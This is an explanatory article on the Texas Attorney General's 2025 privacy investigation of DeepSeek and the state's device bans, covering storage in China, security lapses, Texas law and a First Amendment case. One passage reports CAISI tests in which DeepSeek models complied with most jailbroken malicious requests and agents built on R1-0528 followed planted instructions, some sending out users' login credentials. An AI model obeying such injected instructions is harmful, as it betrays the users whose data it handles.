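# The Texas Attorney General's 2025 investigation of DeepSeek

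## DeepSeek in early 2025 and the evidence about its data handling

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023, and High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also started, owns and funds it. By 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, then banned DeepSeek on state devices, and on 14 February Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, announced that he was investigating the company under the state's privacy law.

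Texas officials say DeepSeek serves the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), China's ruling party. That charge can mean that DeepSeek stores Americans' data in China, that Chinese law would let the state demand the data, that the state has actually obtained it, or that the chatbot censors its answers. Any of these could be true without the others. DeepSeek has admitted that it stores the data in China. None of the main tests and inquiries published in 2025 found that the Chinese state had obtained a user's data.

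### The app and the weights

High-Flyer made its money in high-speed trading guided by AI. Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS told Congress that this business gave DeepSeek computers and trained staff from the start. DeepSeek released its chatbot app on 10 January 2025. Ten days later it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The app overtook ChatGPT within a week of R1's release.

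Much of the excitement came from a comparison with o1, then the leading reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, R1 scored 97.3% and o1 scored 96.4%. R1 trailed on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. DeepSeek's team had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports and did not test the two models under the same conditions.

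These numbers are now out of date. DeepSeek released V3.1 and an R1 update called R1-0528 later in 2025, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash in April 2026. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the AI testing center at NIST, the US standards agency, estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put the gap at about two months.

DeepSeek released R1 in two forms, and the difference matters in a privacy case. Someone who types a question into the app or the website sends it to DeepSeek's servers, where the company can keep it. But DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the billions of trained numbers that make it work, under the permissive MIT license, so anyone may download the model and run it on machines with no connection to China. Full-size R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs data-center hardware, though DeepSeek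 also released smaller derived models, the smallest with 1.5 billion. CAISI tested V4 Pro by running its weights on cloud-based chips instead of using DeepSeek's own service.

Nearly all the evidence about data handling concerns the hosted service and has little bearing on a copy of the weights on a server in Dallas. An American company that uses such a copy sends DeepSeek nothing, so any danger would have to come from how the model behaves or from dependence on its maker. In its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China raised a separate concern, warning that China was trying to win market share with cheap open-source models. It recommended that the federal government stop buying Chinese AI models and keep them off its devices.

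### What DeepSeek collected and where it went

The plainest evidence on storage is DeepSeek's own privacy policy from early 2025, in which the company told users that it kept their data on servers in the People's Republic of China. The policy covered chat history, device details, and the patterns and rhythm of a person's typing. The typing clause alarmed many readers. DeepSeek later told the South Korean privacy regulator that it had never collected typing data in any country and had written the clause too early, while still designing the service. It then deleted the clause, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The policy shows what DeepSeek reserved the right to collect, which may be more than it did collect, and no outside test seems to have settled whether it ever collected typing data.

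Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, had removed its app from the Italian stores, and did not fall under European data protection law. The authority checked and found the website still open to Italian users. Its emergency order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The order listed several violations: a privacy policy only in English, no stated legal basis for each use of data, no representative in the European Union, and storage in China without the safeguards that European law requires. The authority's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called DeepSeek's answers "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced a fuller investigation. The authority based its finding on storage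 on DeepSeek's own policy and did not trace any data.

The South Korean inquiry went deeper because DeepSeek cooperated and handed over documents. On 24 April 2025, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February, when it suspended downloads in the country. DeepSeek had not asked for consent or mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy. The commission estimated that about 1.5 million people were affected, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). That figure equals 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so it may well count returning users more than once.

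One of the Chinese recipients was Volcano Engine, a cloud business affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. It received the text of users' prompts and technical data about their devices. DeepSeek answered that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance, and that DeepSeek used its cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the product. The commission replied that these purposes did not require whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. DeepSeek had already added an option, missing at launch, for users to keep their prompts out of AI training.

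This is the best-documented case of DeepSeek passing users' conversations to another company in China without telling them. The recipient was a commercial cloud provider, and the commission did not report that any government body had seen the data. Nam Seok, who led the inquiry, said that services such as ChatGPT also transfer data abroad, but he faulted DeepSeek for doing so without notice or permission. The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April with a new privacy policy in Korean. The commission had not yet verified that the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted, an official told the Asia Business Daily (*DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

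### How well DeepSeek protected the data

Early findings indicated that DeepSeek stored data carelessly, which is a problem for all its users, including those for whom storage in China is not a problem.

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz checked DeepSeek's public internet addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. A visitor could have taken full control of the database and perhaps gone further into the company's network. Wiz only listed the database's contents and told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it. Wiz did not say whether anyone else had found the database first.

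NowSecure, a company that sells security tests of mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and monitored its network traffic. NowSecure (2025) reported that DeepSeek had switched off an Apple safeguard that stops apps from sending unencrypted data. As a result, the app sent some device registration data unencrypted, including the phone's language setting and operating system. The app also used an obsolete encryption method, triple DES, and stored the key in its own code, where a skilled attacker can extract it. The testers also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone, though an attacker would normally need physical access to the unlocked phone to do this.

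The warning in NowSecure's summary that the app sends "sensitive data" without encryption is broader than the examples behind it. The unencrypted requests NowSecure printed carried device information, and its list of the app's connections shows chat requests going to encrypted addresses. Device information can still identify a person when combined with records that data brokers sell, and one field held the phone's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name. In *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025), a notice to staff and students, the IT department at Canada's University of Waterloo said it had confirmed the missing encryption itself.

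NowSecure also saw the app send data to Volcano Engine, months before the Korean regulator published its findings. The address it checked was in the United States, on an American telecommunications company's network. NowSecure argued that a server's location does not show who can read the data sent to it, since a Chinese operator may still process the data in China. That is right, but for the same reason this sort of traffic test cannot prove where the data ended up. DeepSeek later told the Korean regulator that it had fixed several of the security weaknesses that foreign media had reported.

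### Chinese law and the company's ties to the state

Chinese law would raise concerns even without these lapses. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Cybersecurity Law as it stood in early 2025, network operators had to give technical support to the police and the state security services. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires cooperation when those bodies seek data for national security or a criminal investigation. None of these provisions exempts data about foreigners. The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency without Beijing's approval, which complicates any American official's request for DeepSeek's records.

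So DeepSeek probably could not refuse a lawful demand from Chinese intelligence, and its users might never learn of one. Governments therefore have a reason to keep their secrets out of the app. But this risk comes from the company's position, and it applies to any firm that keeps its data in China.

Critics have looked for closer links between DeepSeek and the Chinese state, most ambitiously in an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China. The committee found that a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en formally holds 99% of DeepSeek and that Liang controls the partnership, so that DeepSeek and High-Flyer work as one business. It also noted that DeepSeek has ties to Zhejiang Lab, a strategic research institute, that Liang had studied under a researcher whose work has military uses, and that DeepSeek is in a state-subsidized technology corridor in Hangzhou, a point Brazil (2025)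 had also made in *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* adds that Liang appeared before the State Council, China's cabinet, and that a High-Flyer company gained official "high-tech" status in 2020.

Much of this is to be expected of a successful Chinese technology company. Subsidies and invitations to Beijing show that the government values DeepSeek and perhaps has leverage over it, but not that the government reads users' chats.

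More specific evidence links DeepSeek to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that US regulators barred from the American market in 2019. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, deciphered deliberately obscured code in the login page of DeepSeek's website and found connections to China Mobile's systems for checking users' identity. Byron Tau (2025) had two academics, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at the University of Calgary, check the work for the Associated Press report *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*. Both confirmed the code was there. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. Reardon thought it likely that the code runs for some users or some ways of logging in. Neither Feroot nor the academics examined the mobile app. DeepSeek and China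 Mobile did not answer the AP's questions.

The House committee built its most serious accusation on this finding. Its summary states flatly that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company (China Mobile). Three pages later, the committee concedes that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed." It then calls the service a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It names no occasion on which a Chinese agency obtained a user's data. As CyberScoop pointed out, the committee was partly endorsing security claims that others had already made, so its report should not count as separate confirmation of them. The committee also accused DeepSeek of copying the abilities of American models and using restricted Nvidia chips, but those charges concern how DeepSeek built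 its models and have no bearing on what happens to users' data.

### Censorship and the behavior of the models

The evidence of censorship is much firmer, although the best-known figure for it has been exaggerated. The House committee wrote in its report, citing someone else's figure, that DeepSeek reportedly alters or suppresses its answers in 85% of cases on topics the CCP considers sensitive. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), changed this to "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses," leaving out the limit to sensitive topics.

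Chinese rules require AI services to reflect "core socialist values." The committee says DeepSeek's answers comply because a filter in the hosted service removes some before the user sees them and because training slants what the model writes. A company that runs the weights itself avoids the filter, but its answers will still be slanted unless it retrains the model. NowSecure gave its clients the same warning when it suggested self-hosting as an alternative to the app.

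NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models and found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives four times as often. CAISI also tested the models with a common "jailbreak," a way of wording a request so that a model complies with requests it would normally refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's researchers had rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and had warned that jailbreaks could make it produce dangerous instructions.

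CAISI's other security test concerned agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the simulated environment, some of them sent out users' login credentials. A business that hosts the weights in Texas could lose data this way to any competent attacker, Chinese or not. None of CAISI's published key findings covers where DeepSeek's own app sends its users' data.

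## The attorney general's investigation under the Texas privacy law

The Texas Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek* (2025) that it was investigating the privacy practices of DeepSeek's AI platform and the company's claim that its model rivals the most advanced in the world, including OpenAI's o1. Paxton had notified DeepSeek that its platform violates the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), the state's general consumer privacy law, and had sent Google and Apple civil investigative demands, which are written orders to hand over documents or answers before the state files any lawsuit. Texas was the first US state to announce an investigation of DeepSeek, according to Miller (2025), in *Chinese app DeepSeek facing privacy investigation in Texas*.

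"DeepSeek appears to be no more than a proxy for the CCP," Paxton said, accusing it of trying to undermine American dominance in AI and steal citizens' data. He worded the proxy claim as a suspicion, and the only specific support for it in the release was DeepSeek's willingness to censor criticism of the Chinese government. But his office stated the alleged privacy violation as fact in the headline on the day it announced the investigation. The office did not mention the most obvious concern, that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China.

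### The demands to Google and Apple

Paxton asked Google and Apple for their analysis of the DeepSeek app and for the documentation DeepSeek had to submit before they offered it to consumers. Both were useful to him because they were American companies with records about a Chinese one. He did not accuse either company of wrongdoing, and the release did not order the app's removal.

Those records could show what DeepSeek told the app stores about the data its app collects, and whether anyone at Google or Apple had spotted a problem. If DeepSeek had declared that the app encrypts everything it sends, the unencrypted traffic that NowSecure recorded would contradict that claim, and Paxton would have the start of a deception case. But app store reviewers examine the app and cannot inspect the developer's servers, so their files could not show what DeepSeek did with chats after they reached China,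 or whether a Chinese agency had read them. The files also would not help in comparing R1 with o1.

The release does not name the law behind the demands. Paxton could have used the TDPSA or the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the older Texas law against false or misleading business conduct. Under the TDPSA, he needs "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has violated the act. He must then follow a procedure borrowed from Texas antitrust law and reproduced by Justia in *Section 15.10. Civil Investigative Demands* (2023). It lets him send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant material, including companies he does not suspect. Each demand must list every section of law that may have been violated, so the demands sent to Google and Apple should show which violations Paxton was investigating, but neither seems to have become public.

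The two companies could not easily ignore the attorney general's demands. A recipient has at most 20 days to ask a court to narrow or cancel a demand, and the court presumes that the attorney general acted in good faith unless there is evidence otherwise. Someone who knows the facts must swear that the company has handed over everything requested. Hiding or falsifying documents to evade a demand is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, a year in jail, or both. Recipients sometimes challenge demands successfully. In one case described in a Texas court opinion, a corporation petitioned against a DTPA demand, and the attorney general's office narrowed it in response.

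Google, Apple and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Smalley reported in *Texas investigating DeepSeek for violating data privacy law*. That is little evidence of whether they cooperated. Material produced under a demand is confidential by default, so Google and Apple may have complied in full without the public knowing.

### What the privacy act requires of a chatbot

The TDPSA took effect on 1 July 2024. Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 541. Consumer Data Protection*, it covers any company that does business in Texas or makes a product or service Texans consume, if the company processes or sells personal data and is not a small business under federal rules. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose app is popular in the United States, fits that description. It could try to claim the small-business exemption, but the federal agency that defines the term generally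 counts affiliated companies together, and DeepSeek has the same owner as a hedge fund.

The act protects Texans only in a private or household capacity. It covers a man who asks the chatbot about his own tax return, but not when he pastes in a client's accounts at work, and it doesn't cover a state employee who uploads a draft budget. The act therefore largely excludes office secrets, which a government has most reason to keep from a foreign power.

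DeepSeek could owe several duties to private users. It must publish a clear privacy notice that explains what kinds of data it handles and why, what kinds it shares and with what kinds of third parties, and how users can exercise their rights. It may collect only what it reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed. When users ask, it must confirm whether it is processing their data and let them see, correct, delete or get a copy of it. It normally has 45 days to respond. Users can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some kinds of automated profiling.

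A stricter rule covers sensitive data. This includes information that reveals a person's religion, health diagnosis, sexuality or immigration status, anything collected from a child the company knows to be under 13, and a location accurate to within 1,750 feet. A company needs an adult's consent before it processes any of this, and clicking "accept" on general terms of use does not count. People often tell chatbots about their illnesses, so DeepSeek and any other chatbot company that relies on its general terms may well have broken this rule. DeepSeek could reply that the act leaves companies free to provide a service the user specifically requested.

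The duty to maintain reasonable security fits the published evidence best. Wiz found an open database and NowSecure found unencrypted traffic, and both look like security failures the act covers. The later Korean finding that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine without telling them would be harder to use in Texas, even if DeepSeek had done the same with Texans' prompts. The TDPSA requires a company to disclose what it shares with third parties, but a contractor that handles data on the company's behalf is not a third party. DeepSeek described Volcano Engine as a cloud services supplier, which may make it such a contractor.

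The act does not restrict storing data abroad. A company need not keep Texans' data in the United States, get permission to export it, or name the destination country in its privacy notice. Italy's regulator could object to storage in China because European law regulates such transfers, but Paxton had no equivalent rules to enforce.

The act may even help a company that hands data to a government. It preserves a company's ability to comply with an inquiry or subpoena from federal, state, local "or other governmental authorities," and DeepSeek could argue that a Chinese agency is one of these. A Texas judge might well reject that reading, and the company would also have to prove that its actions were necessary and proportionate. Still, legislators worried mainly about foreign intelligence services would probably have written the clause differently.

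### Notice, cure and penalties

The attorney general has sole power to enforce the TDPSA, and Texans cannot sue under it themselves. Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a written notice identifying the specific provisions at issue, then allow it a 30-day "cure period" to fix the problem. The company avoids the suit if it fixes the violation in that time and sends the attorney general a written statement saying so, with documents showing how it did. It must also have told the affected consumer about the fix, if it has contact details, and changed its internal policies where necessary.

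If Paxton sent his notice on 14 February 2025, the earliest he could sue was 16 March, 30 days later. The maximum penalty is $7,500 per violation, so if the state proved 1,000 violations, for example, DeepSeek would owe at most $7.5 million. The act does not define how to count violations. If each affected Texan counted as one, the total could be far higher.

The act imposes penalties only for violations that follow the cure period, or for breaking a promise made in the written statement. All 1,000 violations in the example would therefore have to occur after the 30 days. DeepSeek had already secured the database that Wiz found, so it would not increase the penalty. A court can also order a company to stop violating the act, and the state can recover its legal costs.

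The cure period encourages companies to fix violations quickly, which helps users if the problem is a missing consent form or a broken deletion process. It does much less to keep users' data from the Chinese government. Paxton would have no case under the TDPSA if DeepSeek rewrote its privacy notice, asked for consent to process sensitive data, encrypted its traffic and answered every deletion request. DeepSeek could do all of this and still keep users' chats on servers in China, where Chinese intelligence could demand them.

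It is unclear whether the 30 days began in February. The release mentions a notice but no deadline. When the Texas Attorney General's Office later put TP-Link, Alibaba and others on notice, it announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Takes Legal Action Against Chinese Companies* that they had 30 days to comply. The notice to DeepSeek may have set the same deadline, but Paxton's office does not appear to have published it.

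### How well the accusations fit the law

Paxton did not publicly identify the provision DeepSeek had violated, and MediaPost's *Texas AG Demands Info From Google And Apple About DeepSeek* noted that he had not elaborated on how the app broke the privacy law. A month earlier, he had sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity under the same act over data on Texans' movements, with much more specific allegations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Texas Privacy Enforcement Marches On* (2025), he alleged that the companies processed sensitive data without notice or consent, sold personal data without telling people or letting them opt out, and gave them no way to exercise their rights. The article's entry on DeepSeek has no such list.

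The comparison is a little unfair to Paxton, because the Allstate details come from a lawsuit and he was only starting to investigate DeepSeek. An attorney general who is still collecting documents has good reasons not to disclose his theory. If his notice met the act's requirements, DeepSeek knew exactly what he was alleging, but the public could not tell whether he meant an inadequate consent form or data being sent to Beijing.

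The claim about o1 fits the TDPSA less well, because nothing in that law stops a company from exaggerating how good its product is. The DTPA is a more natural fit. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI under the DTPA, alleging that the company markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). Paxton's office had also settled with a company that it accused of misrepresenting how well its healthcare AI worked, according to the office's own list of achievements, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Leads Nation*.

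Paxton could fairly answer that he never tied the o1 claim to the privacy law. The release cites the TDPSA only for the notice to DeepSeek, and one investigation can cover possible violations of several laws. But a deception case over o1 would be hard to win, because R1's published scores were close enough to o1's to support the loose word "rivals." The state would probably need to show that DeepSeek had misreported R1's scores. Anyone with the right hardware can check them by running the model's weights.

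Some of Paxton's language does not match either law. He accused DeepSeek of "illegally undercutting American technology companies," but offering a cheaper model does not violate a privacy law and rarely harms consumers. Loyalty to the CCP does not violate the TDPSA either, though it could matter in a DTPA case if a company had misled customers about it. King & Spalding's *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations* (2026) describes suits that Texas filed under the DTPA in early 2026 against companies with alleged Chinese ties. DeepSeek, however, had not hidden that it was Chinese or that it kept data in China.

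### Suing a company in Hangzhou

A Texas court would first have to decide whether it had power over DeepSeek, and the state has a respectable argument that it would. Texas sued Yelp, the California review site, under the DTPA for allegedly misleading Texans about medical services at crisis pregnancy centers. The trial court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but an appeals court reversed. TCJL's *15th Court of Appeals Texas Has Specific Jurisdiction Over Yelp* reports that the appeals court found "specific" jurisdiction, which means power over an outside company for claims that arise from its dealings with the state. DeepSeek could object that it offered everyone the same app and did not target Texas, but it collected data from the Texans who used it.

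The DTPA also lets the attorney general demand documents from people outside Texas. Under Justia's text of *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), the attorney general may serve a demand in person on anyone outside the state who has violated the act, and that person then counts as having submitted to Texas jurisdiction. The provision is of limited use because it covers only people who have violated the act, and the demand is meant to find out whether they have. A state law also cannot override the constitutional limits on a court's jurisdiction.

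Texas would also face practical problems in pursuing DeepSeek. China requires foreign litigants to send court papers through its own authorities under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on serving documents abroad, which can take many months. Even if DeepSeek wanted to cooperate, it would need Beijing's approval to hand over data stored in China. If Texas won a penalty, a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it. The state would have to find DeepSeek's money or property in the United States, and a company that gives its app away may not have much there. The router maker TP-Link Systems, which Texas sued a year later, was easier to pursue because it is based in California (Bloomberg Government, *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits*, 2026).

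But a company may obey a regulator it could safely defy. DeepSeek rebuffed Italy's regulator but cooperated with the one in South Korea, where it wanted its app back in the app stores. Texas could have hoped for similar concessions if DeepSeek wanted to keep its American users, though access to one state is worth less than access to a country. For the same reason, a court order restricting the service in Texas might worry DeepSeek more than a fine it could refuse to pay.

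### Where the investigation stands

As of 6 December 2026, news coverage and public web sources showed no lawsuit against DeepSeek, no settlement, no cure statement and no released document from the investigation. Digital Policy Alert's entry, *Attorney General of Texas announced investigation into DeepSeek* (2025), lists only the announcement and gives the status as "under deliberation," but the entry may be out of date. Soon after the investigation began, the law firm Hunton described it as ongoing in *Texas AG Alleges DeepSeek Violates Texas Privacy Law* (2025).

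The closest thing to a result is in the Texas Attorney General's Office's undated list of achievements, where the office takes credit for protecting Texans from a Chinese AI company "that was violating Texas privacy law." The company is presumably DeepSeek, though the list does not name it. The past tense might mean that DeepSeek had changed something in response to the notice, or the office might have been counting the investigation itself as a success. The item does not mention a lawsuit or settlement, as other items on the list do.

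Nathan Johnson, who won the November 2026 election to succeed Paxton, will inherit whatever remains of the case. He is the first Democrat elected Texas attorney general since 1994. *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that he plans to review cases he says were politicized. If he looks at the DeepSeek file, he can see which provisions Paxton's notice named and whether DeepSeek replied.

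## The bans on DeepSeek on state devices

Texas had barred DeepSeek from government devices before Paxton announced his investigation. Paxton acted first, banning the platform from all devices in his office on 28 January 2025. He cited security and the company's "blatant allegiance to the CCP," including its willingness to censor criticism of the Chinese government, according to the official release quoted in *Texas AG opens investigation of DeepSeek*.

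Three days later Abbott extended the ban to every state agency. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) lists six apps: DeepSeek, the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8, and the stock-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. Abbott told the Department of Public Safety (DPS), which runs the state police, and the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, to add them to the prohibited technologies list. State employees and contractors may not download or use anything listed on state-owned devices or on personal devices they use for work.

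Texas was the first state to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to the Associated Press' *Texas governor orders ban on DeepSeek, RedNote for government devices* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott called the banned apps "data-harvesting" and warned of Chinese espionage. He did not claim that DeepSeek had taken any state data, and his office declined to tell the AP more.

### How a product gets onto the list

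The list began with TikTok. On 7 December 2022 Abbott ordered all state agencies to ban TikTok from their devices, and he told DPS and DIR to work out what to do about employees' own phones. They produced the *Model Security Plan for Prohibited Technologies* (2023), which the Office of the Texas Governor published the following month. It applies to state agencies and public universities, including their contractors, interns and anyone else on a state network. Each agency had to write a policy for carrying out the plan and submit it to DPS.

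The plan turned a ban on one app into a standing procedure for banning others. DPS and DIR watch for technologies that threaten the state's sensitive information or critical infrastructure, and recommend bans to state leaders. After the two agencies consult, DIR adds the product to a public list and notifies the other state agencies, which must remove it. The first list, from January 2023, already included WeChat, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Abbott himself ordered DeepSeek added to the list, and did not mention a recommendation from either agency.

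The plan does not require proof that a company has misused data or broken a law. It gives the company no hearing and, unlike the TDPSA, no time to fix the problem.

State employees may not do state business, including reading work email, on a personal phone that has a prohibited app installed, even if they open the app only at home. Agencies must also keep such phones out of rooms and online meetings where staff discuss confidential information.

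In 2023 the legislature wrote part of this system into law with Senate Bill 1893, now in the Texas Government Code's *Use of Certain Social Media Applications and Services on Governmental Entity Devices* (2023). The statute also covers courts, cities and counties, which the model plan does not. But it applies only to TikTok and other social media services that the governor names by proclamation. One ground for naming a service is that a foreign government may be able to demand users' private information from its provider without substantial due process. DeepSeek would probably meet that test because of China's intelligence and security laws, but a chatbot is not a social media service.

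Senate Bill 1893 requires the city of Dallas to keep RedNote off its devices but not to ban DeepSeek. The general ban on DeepSeek at state agencies comes from the governor's orders and the model plan, so a later governor could presumably lift it without a legislative vote. House Bill 127, a 2025 statute, added a narrower restriction that stops public colleges from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software on a published list. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's list, *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers*, includes DeepSeek.

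Abbott also pointed to four directives on China that he had issued in November 2024, before DeepSeek released its app. In two of them, he told agencies and public universities to harden their computer systems and told agencies to divest from China. The other two concerned Chinese operations to force dissidents home and possible threats to critical infrastructure. The directives help explain why Abbott acted so quickly, but he could already ban the app under the model plan.

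### Open weights and exceptions

Abbott's order named "DeepSeek," which is both a company and an app, and agencies had to decide whether he had also banned the downloadable model. McLarty (2025), deputy chief information security officer of the Texas A&M University System, wrote in the notice *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* that DIR had not clarified this. He presumed that the ban covered all of DeepSeek's products because the state's list includes developers as well as software. He told the system's members to block the app, the website and the open-source model on their own equipment, and to stop people from using any of them for state business on personal devices. Texas A&M University's *Cloud Services and Research* still applied the ban to local copies of the model in October 2025.

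The Texas Department of Transportation also treats the whole company as banned. Its *Prohibited Technologies* (2026) lists DeepSeek among developers whose "entire catalogs of products are prohibited." The department derived that list from the state's list of 4 February 2026. UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* uses the narrower wording "DeepSeek (app)," but in a list of examples, where it may just be shorthand. The broad reading looks stronger, so running R1 on an agency server in Austin probably breaks the rules.

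Abbott's complaint about data harvesting does not apply to a copy of the model that sends DeepSeek no data, so the reason for banning such a copy is less clear. A state could still object to the model's slanted answers or to how easily attackers can hijack agents built on it, but Abbott gave neither reason. The transportation department's wording also leaves unclear whether an agency could use a product that runs on DeepSeek's weights if the seller is an American vendor with no corporate tie to DeepSeek.

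Under the model plan, only the head of an agency may approve an exception to the ban, for a law enforcement investigation or another "legitimate business" use, and the agency must report it to DIR. Staff should use the device only for the approved purpose, on a separate or non-state network. Paxton, as head of his own agency, could have approved such an exception for investigators who needed to test the app.

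Exceptions for social media apps are narrower. Senate Bill 1893 allows them only for law enforcement and information security, and the Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology FAQs* rules them out. A professor there may therefore be more likely to get permission to study DeepSeek than to study TikTok.

### The January 2026 update

On 26 January 2026 Abbott added 26 names, roughly doubling the list. He acted after a threat assessment by Texas Cyber Command, a state cybersecurity agency created in June 2025. In a letter dated 20 January, Abbott (2026) had made the command the lead agency for identifying new threats, with DIR and DPS assisting.

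About half of the additions announced in *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) develop AI. They include most of DeepSeek's best-known Chinese rivals in language models: Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan. Abbott also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute; SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, which are known for facial recognition; and the speech recognition company iFlytek. The other additions include battery and television makers, as well as Shein and TP-Link, which Texas has also sued.

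Several of these companies also publish open-weight models, so the list, if read broadly, now keeps state agencies and public universities from using much of China's open AI research. Abbott did not publish the assessment's findings on individual companies with the list, so outsiders cannot tell from his announcement whether the command found a specific fault in, for example, Moonshot AI's products or was concerned mainly that the company is Chinese.

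### The court test of the TikTok ban

Researchers had already challenged the TikTok ban under the First Amendment. The Knight Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, sued in July 2023 on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members included professors at Texas public universities. The coalition said the ban kept faculty from studying TikTok, supervising students' work on it, reviewing other scholars' research and using it in class. It asked the court to exempt only faculty from the ban.

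The coalition lost *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* (2023) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. The outcome depended largely on which legal test Judge Robert Pitman chose. The coalition wanted him to apply the test for public employees' speech, which lets the government limit what employees say as citizens on public matters only as much as it needs to operate efficiently. Texas argued that its devices and networks were a "nonpublic forum," government property not opened to public debate, where limits on speech need only be reasonable and not aimed at suppressing a viewpoint.

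Pitman agreed that the law gives extra protection to both academics and public employees. But he applied the test the state proposed, because Texas was regulating its own property, much like a school's internal mail system in an earlier Supreme Court case. He found the ban neutral because it applied to all public employees, and reasonable because Texas had cited data privacy concerns and professors could still use TikTok on their own phones and networks. When the coalition called those concerns speculative, Pitman quoted the Supreme Court in answering that a state "need not wait until havoc is wreaked."

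He dismissed the case without prejudice, so the coalition can sue again. The Knight Institute's case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, lists the case as concluded and shows no appeal. The ruling does not bind other judges, but it suggests that a suit against the DeepSeek ban would be hard to win. The state owns the devices whatever app is on them, and its evidence about where DeepSeek stores data is stronger than a court applying this test would probably require.

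A challenge over the open weights would have the best chance of success. Pitman relied on professors having another way to use TikTok, and they can likewise try DeepSeek's app on a personal phone. But few professors own the hardware to run full-size R1, so a ban on running it on university machines could stop some research completely. The state's privacy argument is also weakest for that use. Texas could reply that researchers can seek an exception, and that its rule need not be the most reasonable one available.

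Paxton cited DeepSeek's allegiance to the CCP and its censorship among his reasons for banning it from his office, so an employee might argue that he objected to the chatbot's political views. That argument would be weaker against Abbott's order, which he justified by citing data collection and espionage. Pitman also credited the state for singling out one social media app because of legitimate security concerns. Dozens of companies are now on the list, so Texas might have to defend each addition on its own facts.

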